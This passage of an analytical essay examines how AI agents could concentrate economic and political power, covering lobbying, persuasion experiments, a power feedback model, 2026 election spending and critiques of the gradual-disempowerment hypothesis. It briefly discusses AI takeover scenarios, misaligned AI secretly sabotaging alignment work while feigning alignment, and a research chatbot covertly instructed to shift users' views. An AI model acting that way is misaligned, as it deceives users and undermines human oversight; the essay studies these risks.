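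Countries without a leading developer depend on foreign models, which leaves them exposed even if nobody attacks them or charges them high prices. They may underestimate this dependence, because a ministry that buys agents from a local software company may not know that they run on a foreign model. Open-weight models would reduce the dependence but not end it.

Some of these countries have leverage. The Netherlands has no leading model developer, but its government can decide who gets ASML's chipmaking machines. It has restricted their export to China, partly because of American pressure. Control over a key supply gives a country less leverage if it depends on a stronger ally for other things. Restricting that supply also gives customers a reason to develop alternatives, so a state that does this often may lose its leverage.

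### What closes a lead

The toy model leaves out what a follower can learn from the leader. With *n* = 2, a follower that started one unit behind could keep the ratio at 2.7 by cutting its delay to 0.41 units at *t* = 1 and 0.24 at *t* = 2. Ideas and technology would have to spread faster as growth accelerates to keep the ratio steady.

Advances in AI already spread quickly, and following the leader costs much less than leading, as Goldstein and Salib argue. Spies could speed up the spread by copying a model's parameters, though the thief would still need chips to run the model and would not get the next version automatically. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks knowledge alone would help its rivals.

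Researchers also carry knowledge when they move to another company or country. This could matter less if agents do most of the research and only a few people understand how the best models were developed. Trade spreads the results of research as well as the methods. A country that can't design a new drug or a better battery can often buy it, and the gains may be enough to keep its economy close to the leader's.

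Several middle powers that have fallen behind could pool their money, chips and markets. Together they would be harder to threaten than any one of them, and could pay for a model that none could afford alone. They would have to either trust the country that housed the computers or divide the computers among themselves.

Force is the most dangerous way to close a lead. If the United States started to pull clearly ahead, China might attack while it still could, and the United States might do the same if China were about to overtake it. Even a defensive technology could provoke an attack. A nuclear state with highly effective missile defence could strike first without fear of retaliation, so a rival that saw the system coming might attack before the system was ready. The danger could persuade the leading state to slow down or share its gains, but only if it learns of the threat in time and believes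 it.

### Agreements that could limit the race

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commits both states to one kind of restraint in the game above, in the area where they have most to lose from a mistake. The statement includes no inspections, so it works best if both governments would have kept people in charge anyway.

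If each state would gain by cheating on an agreement, the agreement needs a way to detect cheating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could help. Two countries could build their automated forces so that each can verify that the other's forces will obey a treaty, or they could leave enforcement to a neutral AI system. The paper also warns that such commitments might last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. Two leading states could use the same tools to keep everyone else behind.

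Another option is to limit computing power for research. Tadepalli argues that the case for such limits is stronger if extra computing power, and not just AI assistance, explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can judge whether a laboratory has found a better algorithm. A limit on American companies alone would slow the leader and help China catch up, so an American government would probably want China to accept one too.

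Countries have more reason to agree to share power or resources before anyone knows which of them will lead, because an agreement insures each against losing. Once one country is far ahead, it has much less to gain from a bargain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends making such agreements early. It also recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries. These measures would make it harder for one government to cut off the rest, though a country outside the group might still see the group as a coalition against it.

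## How economic and political power reinforce each other

A government that wants to limit computing power for AI research has to overcome opposition from the companies that would lose money from the limit. These companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying, election campaigns and media. If this spending wins them favorable rules, those rules protect their profits, which pay for more influence. The economist Luigi Zingales described this loop in 2017, as Akimitsu notes in *Artificial Intelligence*.

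A law that turns a company's political influence into more economic power can look harmless. The largest supermarket chain in the invented country might ask for a law that requires a yearly safety audit of every purchasing agent. An audit that costs $1 million equals 0.01% of yearly sales for a chain that sells $10 billion worth of food, but 5% for a grocer that sells $20 million worth. Few grocers have a profit margin that large, so some give up their agents or close, and the chain gains their customers. The audits may also make agents safer, which makes it hard for voters and ministers to tell whether the law serves the public, the chain or both.

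Companies that rose in an open market can turn against it once they lead. Akimitsu cites Rajan and Zingales, who argued in 2003 that the main threat to open markets is established firms gaining control over the rules meant to restrain them.

### What agents add to lobbying

Agents make it cheap to draft arguments, amendments and whole bills. If a detailed submission to a ministry costs $50,000 in legal fees, a trade association with $5 million can pay for a hundred and a tenants' group with $5,000 can't pay for any. If agents cut the cost to $500, the association can send 10,000 and the tenants ten. No ministry can give 10,000 submissions much attention, so the tenants' ten probably matter more than the association's last 9,000. Cheap drafting could narrow the gap in influence. But a minister still has time for only a few meetings, and the companies that pay a large part of the country's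 taxes will still get them.

Agents could also flood public consultations. American agencies generally have to invite comments on proposed rules and respond to the significant points. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 8.5 million produced by a campaign funded by broadband companies. The campaign used stock phrases and other people's names, and didn't need language models. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a health-care proposal in Idaho, more than half of all the government received, before he withdrew them. People who later tried to tell such comments from human ones did no better than chance.

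Neither case shows that fake comments changed a rule. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count letters, so one well-researched objection can matter more than a million copies of a slogan. The greater danger may be that officials stop trusting comments from strangers and listen only to people they know, which would favour companies with regular access to them.

The least visible change could come from advice inside ministries. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. In the invented country, an official drafting a bill on AI suppliers would probably use an agent that runs on one of those suppliers' models. Even if the supplier planned no bias, the agent's advice could favor companies if the model had learned about regulation mostly from documents they had paid for.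 The official would need a second, independent adviser to notice.

### How well AI persuades voters

AI is already better than very skilled people at changing political opinions in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the British policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more. Models also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers.

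The models' advantage over the debaters came from the amount of information they could supply. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The researchers warn that campaigns and lobbying firms with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case.

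*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with 76,977 people, suggests that money buys less of an advantage than this warning implies. It estimates that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A modestly funded campaign could therefore build a persuasive model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the technique that critics of online campaigning fear most, added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

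Researchers paid people to have all of these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject at the end.

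The secret campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 percentage point for the campaign and 21 for the conversation. The campaign's effect could be due to chance, since its plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The secret version had few chances to argue because people seldom talked about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The instructions did work when people discussed the subject. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that had similar instructions, and opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations.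 More than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

A small effect could still matter if one company reaches enough people. If a quarter of voters used the same assistant and it moved them by 1 point, the result would change by 0.25 points, enough to decide only a very close vote. A campaign could get the same change by drawing 1.2% of voters into one openly persuasive conversation, or about 3% if only 40% of the effect lasted until election day. Velez and colleagues argue that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to put customers off.

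This result is less reassuring about ministries. Secret persuasion had little effect on voters because they rarely discussed basic income, but an official who uses an agent to help write AI regulation discusses the subject with it all day. A slanted agent would also have to influence only a few dozen officials, not millions of voters. No experiment has tested whether such an agent can change the rules that officials write.

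### A model of the loop

A simple model can show when this loop grows and when it dies out. It tracks a small group's economic advantage and its political advantage over everyone else. Each year, every point of economic advantage adds *a* points of political advantage, and every point of political advantage adds *b* points of economic advantage. Both also fade. If a quarter of each disappears every year, then

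economic advantage next year = 0.75 × economic advantage + *b* × political advantage

political advantage next year = 0.75 × political advantage + *a* × economic advantage.

At the borderline between growth and decline, each advantage gains exactly as much as it loses to fading. Political advantage times *b* equals economic advantage times its fading rate, and economic advantage times *a* equals political advantage times its fading rate. Multiplying the two equations cancels the advantages and shows that *a* × *b* equals the product of the two fading rates. The loop grows only if *a* × *b* is larger than that product, which is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 here.

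When *a* is 0.3, the loop dies out if *b* is 0.2, because 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. It grows if *b* is 0.3, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The table shows the economic advantage over time of a group that starts with a 10-point economic advantage and no political advantage.

| Year | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 57 |

Both groups lose a large part of their lead in the first few years, because political influence takes time to build up. Someone who compared year 5 with year 0 would conclude that competition was working in both cases, although the second group eventually gains about 5% a year without limit.

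These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for AI companies, and no real advantage grows forever. In the model, a country can keep the product below the threshold without cutting every link between money and politics, as long as the links are weak enough or advantages fade fast enough.

The fading rates represent everything that wears an advantage down. New competitors, imitation, antitrust cases and taxes reduce economic advantage. Elections, court rulings, press investigations and the retirement of friendly ministers reduce political advantage. Each of these could weaken. New competitors enter more slowly if suppliers refuse them their best models, and taxes bring in less if owners can move their capital abroad. Newspapers investigate less if they depend on a few companies for readers and income. A change of government might also reduce political advantage less,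 because a new minister could inherit the agents that advised the last one.

Institutions that usually restrain wealth can also strengthen the link between money and politics. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Mordecai Kurz gives the example of the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give the money directly to candidates. In the model, such a ruling raises *a*.

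### How a slow process becomes hard to reverse

If the fading rates stay fixed, cutting *b* from 0.3 back to 0.2 will stop the growth no matter when the reform happens. But a group with political advantage can use it to lower those rates, for example by weakening the tax office or appointing sympathetic judges. If both rates fall from 0.25 to 0.15, the threshold falls from 0.0625 to 0.0225, and the group's advantages grow by more than 9% a year even with *b* at 0.2. Reformers would then have to get *b* below 0.075 to stop the growth by changing *b* alone.

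A reform that would have been enough in one decade can therefore fail in the next. This can happen gradually, as the tax office loses some staff, a few court cases take longer, and a regulator hires its advisers from the industry it supervises. Reformers then need a larger reform, but they have to pursue it through courts, newspapers and parliaments that have become weaker.

The group can also respond to a reform. Akimitsu cites Acemoglu and Robinson, who showed in a 2008 formal model how elites can invest in informal power to weaken the effect of changes in formal institutions. If a new law cuts *b* from 0.3 to 0.2, the group could spend more on lobbying and raise *a* from 0.3 to 0.45. Their product would then be 0.09, the same as before the law.

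In the model, power becomes increasingly hard to displace, but a large enough reform would still work. People outside the group would lose power permanently only if they could no longer raise the rates at which the group's power fades. That could happen if agents that obey only their owners had taken over the offices, courts and police forces that would carry out a reform. A country could be far into the loop without being close to this point.

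### Money in the 2026 American elections

The congressional elections of November 2026 tested how well AI companies can turn money into influence. Most of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

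The industry is divided over how AI should be regulated. Its largest political funding network, Leading the Future, favours light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

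Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain a supporter. Its largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

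Cryptocurrency companies spent even more and did little better. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the two industries' spending together. The side they supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. They spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. More than $64 million of the combined spending was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio, so these totals are weak evidence about AI companies.

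The results are weaker evidence against the power of money than they look. Democrats won Senate seats that November even in Kansas and South Carolina, so many of the Republicans the industry supported might have lost anyway. AI groups had also avoided most of the races that could have tested their influence. A week before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. If they were right, public opinion restrained the industry even before voting began.

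Win rates can also overstate a group's effect on elections. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, reported success in 86 of its 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing a likely winner may still earn gratitude, and therefore influence, even if it doesn't change the result.

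Campaign money can also influence lawmakers through fear. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for defeating the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, and White argues that much of the network's influence over Congress has come from lawmakers' fear of similar treatment. Brown won in 2026 despite the $64 million, which should make the threat less frightening. But election results don't show which bills lawmakers dropped because of such threats. AI groups seem to have wanted this kind of influence, since Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes their aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

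### Votes on data centres

Voters had a more direct say on the data centres that agents run in. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several of its towns banned data centres, and others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. A measure in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development costing over $450 million. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes many of these votes to anger about electricity bills and pollution.

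The votes are good evidence that people can still stop powerful companies from getting what they want. But they took place where residents already cared enough to put the question on the ballot, and some were only advisory. A company that can't build in one town can try another town or country. The votes also didn't address who controls the models or what agents may do.

Taxes affect the loop more directly, because political decisions about them can add to profits. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a cost approaching a projected $3.3 billion (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, campaigned to end the exemption, although the state legislature would have to do it. Voters may be less willing to tax wealth itself. A California wealth tax was trailing in the count the day after the election,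 even as candidates backed by billionaires lost elsewhere (Gioino 2026, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*).

### Whether separate powers will keep checking each other

The November results fit an objection to the idea of a loop. States regulate markets, public opinion influences governments, and courts restrain both. If one kind of power grows too strong, the others check it, so a society that starts out healthy should stay healthy. In the model, a healthy society is one where *a* × *b* is well below the threshold, so any advantage a group gains dies out.

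The United States has made such a correction before. Between 1895 and 1904, more than 2,000 firms merged into 157 conglomerates, and Kurz estimates that monopoly profits reached 31% of corporate income in the decades before the First World War. Reformers under Theodore Roosevelt and later Franklin Roosevelt won elections at a time when business influence over politics was notorious, and they used that power to break up or regulate many of the monopolies. Kurz thinks the problem returned after 1981, and he estimates that monopoly profits are now about 25% of corporate income.

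Kulveit and colleagues reply that the links between economy, state and culture don't inherently favour human interests. A government can use its control over the economy to protect citizens or to rob them. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. If one part of society stops serving people, the links that used to correct it can instead spread the damage to the other parts.

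They also argue that one institution can rescue another only by taking on more of the burden. A state that protects people from manipulative AI-made media has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it power over what citizens read. More direct democracy would limit that power but leave the state more exposed to manipulated opinion. Companies, ministries and media all have an incentive to replace people with AI, so they may weaken together, leaving none strong enough to correct the others.

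The first two arguments apply to any society, including the many in which checks and balances have worked well enough, so the conclusion depends mostly on the third. Both Roosevelts governed when factories needed workers and the army needed soldiers, and the towns that banned data centres in 2026 did so while people still did most jobs. If checks work because institutions depend on people, their past success doesn't show that they would survive without that dependence. But Kulveit and colleagues haven't measured how much these checks depend on it. A court may keep its authority largely because everyone expects everyone else to obey it, and that expectation could outlast the need for human workers.

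Rivalry among the powerful could also survive automation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, according to Sledge, while OpenAI's president supports Leading the Future. Neither network needed voters' labour to oppose the other. Such rivalry makes it harder for one company to write the rules alone, but it protects everyone else only as long as the rivals must compete for public support and can't do better by agreeing on the rules among themselves.

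## Whether this differs from ordinary competition

A sceptic can accept every mechanism described so far and still deny that anything new is happening, because companies competed for customers and favourable laws long before they had AI agents. Railways, oil refining and mainframe computers each produced companies that seemed unbeatable until courts, imitators or the next technology weakened them. The US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and IBM, which dominated mainframes, lost control of the personal computer to makers of cheaper copies. Agents should spread faster than those technologies did, because a firm can rent them by the hour and last year's best model is soon cheap. Democracies also have antitrust law, taxes and elections to correct what competition doesn't. On this view, a supermarket chain that uses better agents to get cheaper tomatoes is doing what chains used to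 do with better lorries and warehouses, and shoppers benefit.

The objection that this is ordinary competition fits much of what has happened since 2023. No AI supplier has a monopoly, model prices have fallen and voters have stopped some data centres. Anyone who expects a different outcome this time has to identify a limit on past winners that agents remove.

### When were humans in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen made a version of this objection in February 2025 in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a Marginal Revolution post replying to Kulveit and colleagues. He called their argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but asked when humans were ever in control. He expected a fairly decentralised future, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances, because people were already copying DeepSeek's models for very small sums.

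Cowen also argues that anyone would be helpless against a society that coordinated against them, with or without AI. This hardly ever happens, except to extreme criminals, because people collude too little to exploit lone individuals. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude any better, and points out that rich people don't collude much either.

But people can lose bargaining power without any collusion. The growers in the invented country face one dominant buyer because its rivals fell behind, and pricing agents can keep prices high without an agreement. Individuals have also been safe partly because they were useful, since a worker who is treated badly can leave only if another employer wants workers.

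Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, objects that Cowen rebuts a claim about collusion that Kulveit and colleagues never made. He agrees that no single group was ever in charge. But people's decisions still shaped events, because systems that failed people badly enough broke down or had to change. He adds a premise that he thinks Kulveit and colleagues left unstated, that owners will let their agents act alone because an owner who approves every step loses to one who doesn't. Cheap copies don't remove this pressure, since they expose every owner to it.

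This premise is convincing about daily decisions but less so about ownership. Investors already let fund managers trade without asking first, and still collect the returns. Owners would lose power only if they could no longer take back control of those decisions.

### What earlier machines still needed

Trammell and Patel identify a limit on winners' gains that AI agents could remove. In the past, capital and labour complemented each other, so the more the rich invested, the more they needed workers and the less each new tool earned. A workshop owner with ten workers, for example, gets little from an eleventh hammer. If that hammer could swing itself, it would be as useful as the tenth, however few workers there were. Trammell and Patel therefore think that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end, and that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI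 investors would own most of the wealth.

This differs from railways and oil, but only to the extent that machines replace people. While a large part of the work still requires people, adding agents can raise wages, and the old limit still partly applies.

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complains that economists writing about the world after AGI (AI that can do nearly all human work) tend to change the numbers in their models but not the structure. He concedes that this approach mostly worked for earlier technologies. A sceptic can take that record as a reason to keep using the approach until someone shows that the structure has changed.

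### Whether the real subject is capitalism

Some readers accept the danger but blame capitalism. They say companies already pursue profit at people's expense, and agents only make them better at it. In the Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander illustrated where this could lead with two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. The two could trade forever without a human customer. Alexander admitted that he didn't know whether a whole economy could form such a loop.

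Capitalism is only part of the explanation, because a change of ownership would redistribute income but would not by itself restore people's ability to refuse. If every citizen of the invented country held an equal share in every company, profits would be spread evenly, but the ministry would still depend on two suppliers, five people would still write each chain's purchasing policy, and the officials who could have refused an unlawful order would still be gone. A country without private companies would also be under pressure to automate its army if its rivals did.

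Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue in *How AI Fails Us* that the problem is instead the kind of AI people choose to build. They say that trying to build autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite, and they prefer AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation. If they are right, governments could prevent some of the concentration by paying for different tools, but companies would still buy tools that replace people wherever those were cheaper.

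### Davidson's criticism

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, makes a more detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that the convincing versions of the hypothesis either need misaligned AI (here, systems that don't serve their owners' interests) or end with a few people holding power. He can imagine all humans losing power even if AI is aligned, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

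Davidson's economic argument is that people will own the capital. If agents do all the work without pay, all income goes to human owners. If agents earn wages, competition among easily copied agents could push wages down to the cost of running an agent, which would leave the agents nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people. He sees no competitive reason to let agents own property, because an owner can let an agent make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the profit.

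He makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money decide what sells. Those who consume things that harm them will visibly do worse, and others will copy the people who flourish.

Davidson accepts that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose work they no longer need. But he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power too. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and a small group that repeatedly faces the same choice can learn to cooperate. He also thinks it could be a mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people.

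Finally, Davidson argues much of the work can wait. A coup may succeed before anyone can respond, whereas people can watch a gradual problem develop, understand it better and use more capable AI to solve it. The hypothesis is also most distinctive if AI stays somewhat misaligned for years, a state he suspects is unstable. Systems aligned enough to help would improve their successors' alignment, while badly misaligned ones might secretly sabotage that work and pretend to be aligned.

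Most of this supports the claim that power could concentrate. Davidson writes that economic forces point strongly towards power concentrating among humans, and that this could happen without anyone seeking power, because elites let markets, competition and cultural change take their course. He disputes the claim that the elites would also lose power.

His advice to wait suits a case where everyone loses power better than one where power concentrates, because those who gain from concentration would resist a late reform.

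Davidson also described a scenario that challenges his own view, with about twenty frontier AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms that sell AI products. People prefer assistants that flatter them, and they treat warnings as attacks by a hostile faction. Developers stop offering AI that is truthful about awkward subjects because it makes them look bad. Rival states can't commit to a deal because each would have to let the other's AI inspect its own, and neither trusts the other's AI. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he still doesn't consider it a major risk if alignment is solved, because employees of AI companies would have strong reasons to want truthful systems and the companies could use such systems internally.

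### The authors' replies

Kulveit and two of his co-authors, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, replied in the discussion of Davidson's post. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. He asks whom a government's AI agents would be aligned with. If they serve the state as an institution, a president who wants something else may end up merely approving what they prepare. If they serve the president personally, the country is moving from a republic towards a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

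Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the agents' goals, and why agents serving the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people. The exchange didn't settle either question. Citizens could lose influence in both of Kulveit's cases, since power would move either to machinery that nobody directs or to one person.

Kulveit replied that property owners keep their income only while a state enforces their rights, so people who live on capital depend more heavily on the state. Davidson countered that property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud answered that people can survive a theft if they still earn wages. A worker who earns $50,000 a year and loses $50,000 in savings has lost one year's pay, while someone who lives on the returns from $1 million and loses it has no income left.

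Duvenaud added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another participant pointed out that these investment restrictions would probably also keep out AI systems, so they would mainly concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest. A stock-market listing removes that barrier, but Anthropic's plans would give ordinary shareholders a share of the profits and almost no control.

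Davidson suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI and legally requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. They would still need the state to protect their investments, but taking away property that everyone holds might be harder than cutting a benefit.

Krueger doubts that leaders would cooperate even if they understood the danger, because they would have to divide the gains from cooperation and there is no obviously correct way to do so. Two states that could gain 100 between them by slowing down might each demand 60 and end up with nothing. Krueger also thinks some leaders would knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. A truthful adviser can't prevent this, because the leader already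 knows the AI will take over and accepts it.

### The British kings

Kulveit used the British monarchy to show how formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what these officials collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer sets the taxes or decides how the money is spent.

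One commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and James II both defied Parliament, and Charles was executed and James deposed. Later kings gave up their remaining power after seeing revolutions in America and France. The closest parallel would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and other countries then surrendering, which is much nearer to an ordinary AI takeover than to a gradual loss of influence.

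The same commenter also saw a gradual cause. The best writers were mostly commoners, and they persuaded some aristocrats that people should have more power. AI writers might similarly persuade people to hand power to AI. But few writers on the aristocrats' side were as witty as Voltaire, whereas anyone could produce good AI writing. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI writing, their work might be almost as engaging as the rest.

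Another participant noted that medieval kings had never been as powerful as their titles suggested. Nobles put up with a king because his court settled disputes between them, and they could remove him if he became too unpopular.

The history of the kings is better evidence that rulers depend on other people than that they can keep their titles after losing power. Charles I needed taxes from Parliament, and his opponents could raise an army against him. His case gives little reason to expect similar limits on a ruler whose AI agents collect the taxes and do the fighting.

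### Whether owning capital protects people

Aristocrats owned most of the capital when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost their position. Millidge gives several reasons in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and most of the growth went to new firms in which landowners held no shares. Nobody could invest in everything, just as nobody today can invest in every start-up. Landowners also couldn't judge what a site was worth to a factory owner, so they couldn't charge its full value. Even investors who choose well have less control over a company than the managers who understand it.

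Millidge concludes that any leak of value to newcomers will eventually dilute the original owners. How fast this happens depends heavily on the size of the leak. If newcomers capture a fraction *l* of the growth that owners would need to keep up with the economy, the owners' wealth grows at (1 − *l*) times the economy's rate. By the time the economy is *G* times larger, their share of it has fallen to *G*^(−*l*) of what it was.

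| Part that goes to newcomers | Owners' remaining share when the economy is 1,000 times larger | Growth in owners' wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% of the original share | 933-fold |
| 10% | 50% | 501-fold |
| 50% | 3% | 32-fold |

If only 1% of new value goes to others, incumbents keep nearly all their relative power even after enormous growth. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, which would make them much richer but leave them with little of their relative power.

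The newcomers who overtook the landowners in the industrial revolution were people. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up their own capital this time, but if agents can't own property, the wealth that today's AI investors lose will go to other people. That would work against entrenchment, because those investors could lose their lead as the landowners did. Trammell and Patel expect the most patient investors to stay ahead for generations. Which forecast is right depends largely on whether large investors can buy into whatever grows fastest.

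Property rights also have to last. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, summarises Assadi's case as resting on property rights being a stable way to coordinate. An owner who helps to take someone else's property weakens the rule that protects her own. A commenter on Millidge's post doubts that this would restrain a very powerful AI that disliked the results, since it could abolish the system or rebuild it without human property rights. *Keeping capital is the challenge* raises the more ordinary difficulty that, as convincing fakes get cheaper, owners will find it harder to prove what they own or check that they are receiving everything due to them. Large funds can pay for audits that small savers can't afford.

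These questions hardly matter to many people, because they own so little. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people who enter the transition with few savings could be unable to support themselves if AI takes their jobs.

### Machines that copy themselves

Ownership can also fail if what people own stops producing anything for them. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an economy where machines use electricity to make both consumer goods and new machines. The supply of electricity is fixed at 1, and the economy has to replace all its machines in every period. With *H* machines, people can consume

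*F*(*H*, 1) − *H*,

where *F* is total output. A simple formula illustrates the trade-off: *F*(*H*, *E*) = 4*HE* / (*H* + *E*), where *E* is electricity. One machine produces 2 units, of which one replaces the machine and one goes to people, and this is the best they can do. Three machines produce 3 units, which only just replaces the machines and leaves nothing for people.

The software in each machine determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it turns to consumer goods. An efficient machine makes one copy. A small error could create machines that make 1.1 copies each and only 0.9 units of goods. If these start as 1% of all machines and multiply at that rate while the others only replace themselves, they become the majority after 49 periods. More machines then share the same electricity, and less of the output reaches people.

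If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, prices can stop faulty machines from spreading. Copies of these machines can sell for nothing, so a firm that runs one gets only 0.9 for its goods, pays 1 for electricity, and is better off leaving it unplugged. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest and spread.

Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the cases in between. Buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with a random error of up to *a* in either direction. An efficient machine never shows more than 1 + *a*, so buyers can safely reject any copies whose producer shows more. Even then, a machine that makes *h* copies multiplies by at least

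*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

per period, where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. Suppose errors range up to 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is then caught only 0.5% of the time and multiplies by about 1.005. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers can see the software perfectly, the only stable outcome is one where machines make nothing but machines and human consumption is zero.

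The proof requires large errors to become vanishingly rare near the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the same machine 5% of the time, and its kind could die out. Buyers in the model also see only the latest result. With records of earlier generations, they could average out the errors and notice a line of machines that always makes too many copies. Nobody in the model can repair the software. The proof suggests that markets may not remove small faults on their own, but real buyers have more ways to find and fix them than buyers in the model do.

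People in this economy own all the firms and all the electricity, and they can unplug any machine. They still own everything in the final state, but the machines and the electricity are worth nothing. This is a much stranger failure than a monopoly, and Hadfield and Koh point out that the theorem that competitive markets are efficient does not hold here. The result also supports Davidson, because the machines stop serving their owners' interests. It does not support the claim that a few people would gain, since every owner loses.

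### Institutions that set the pace

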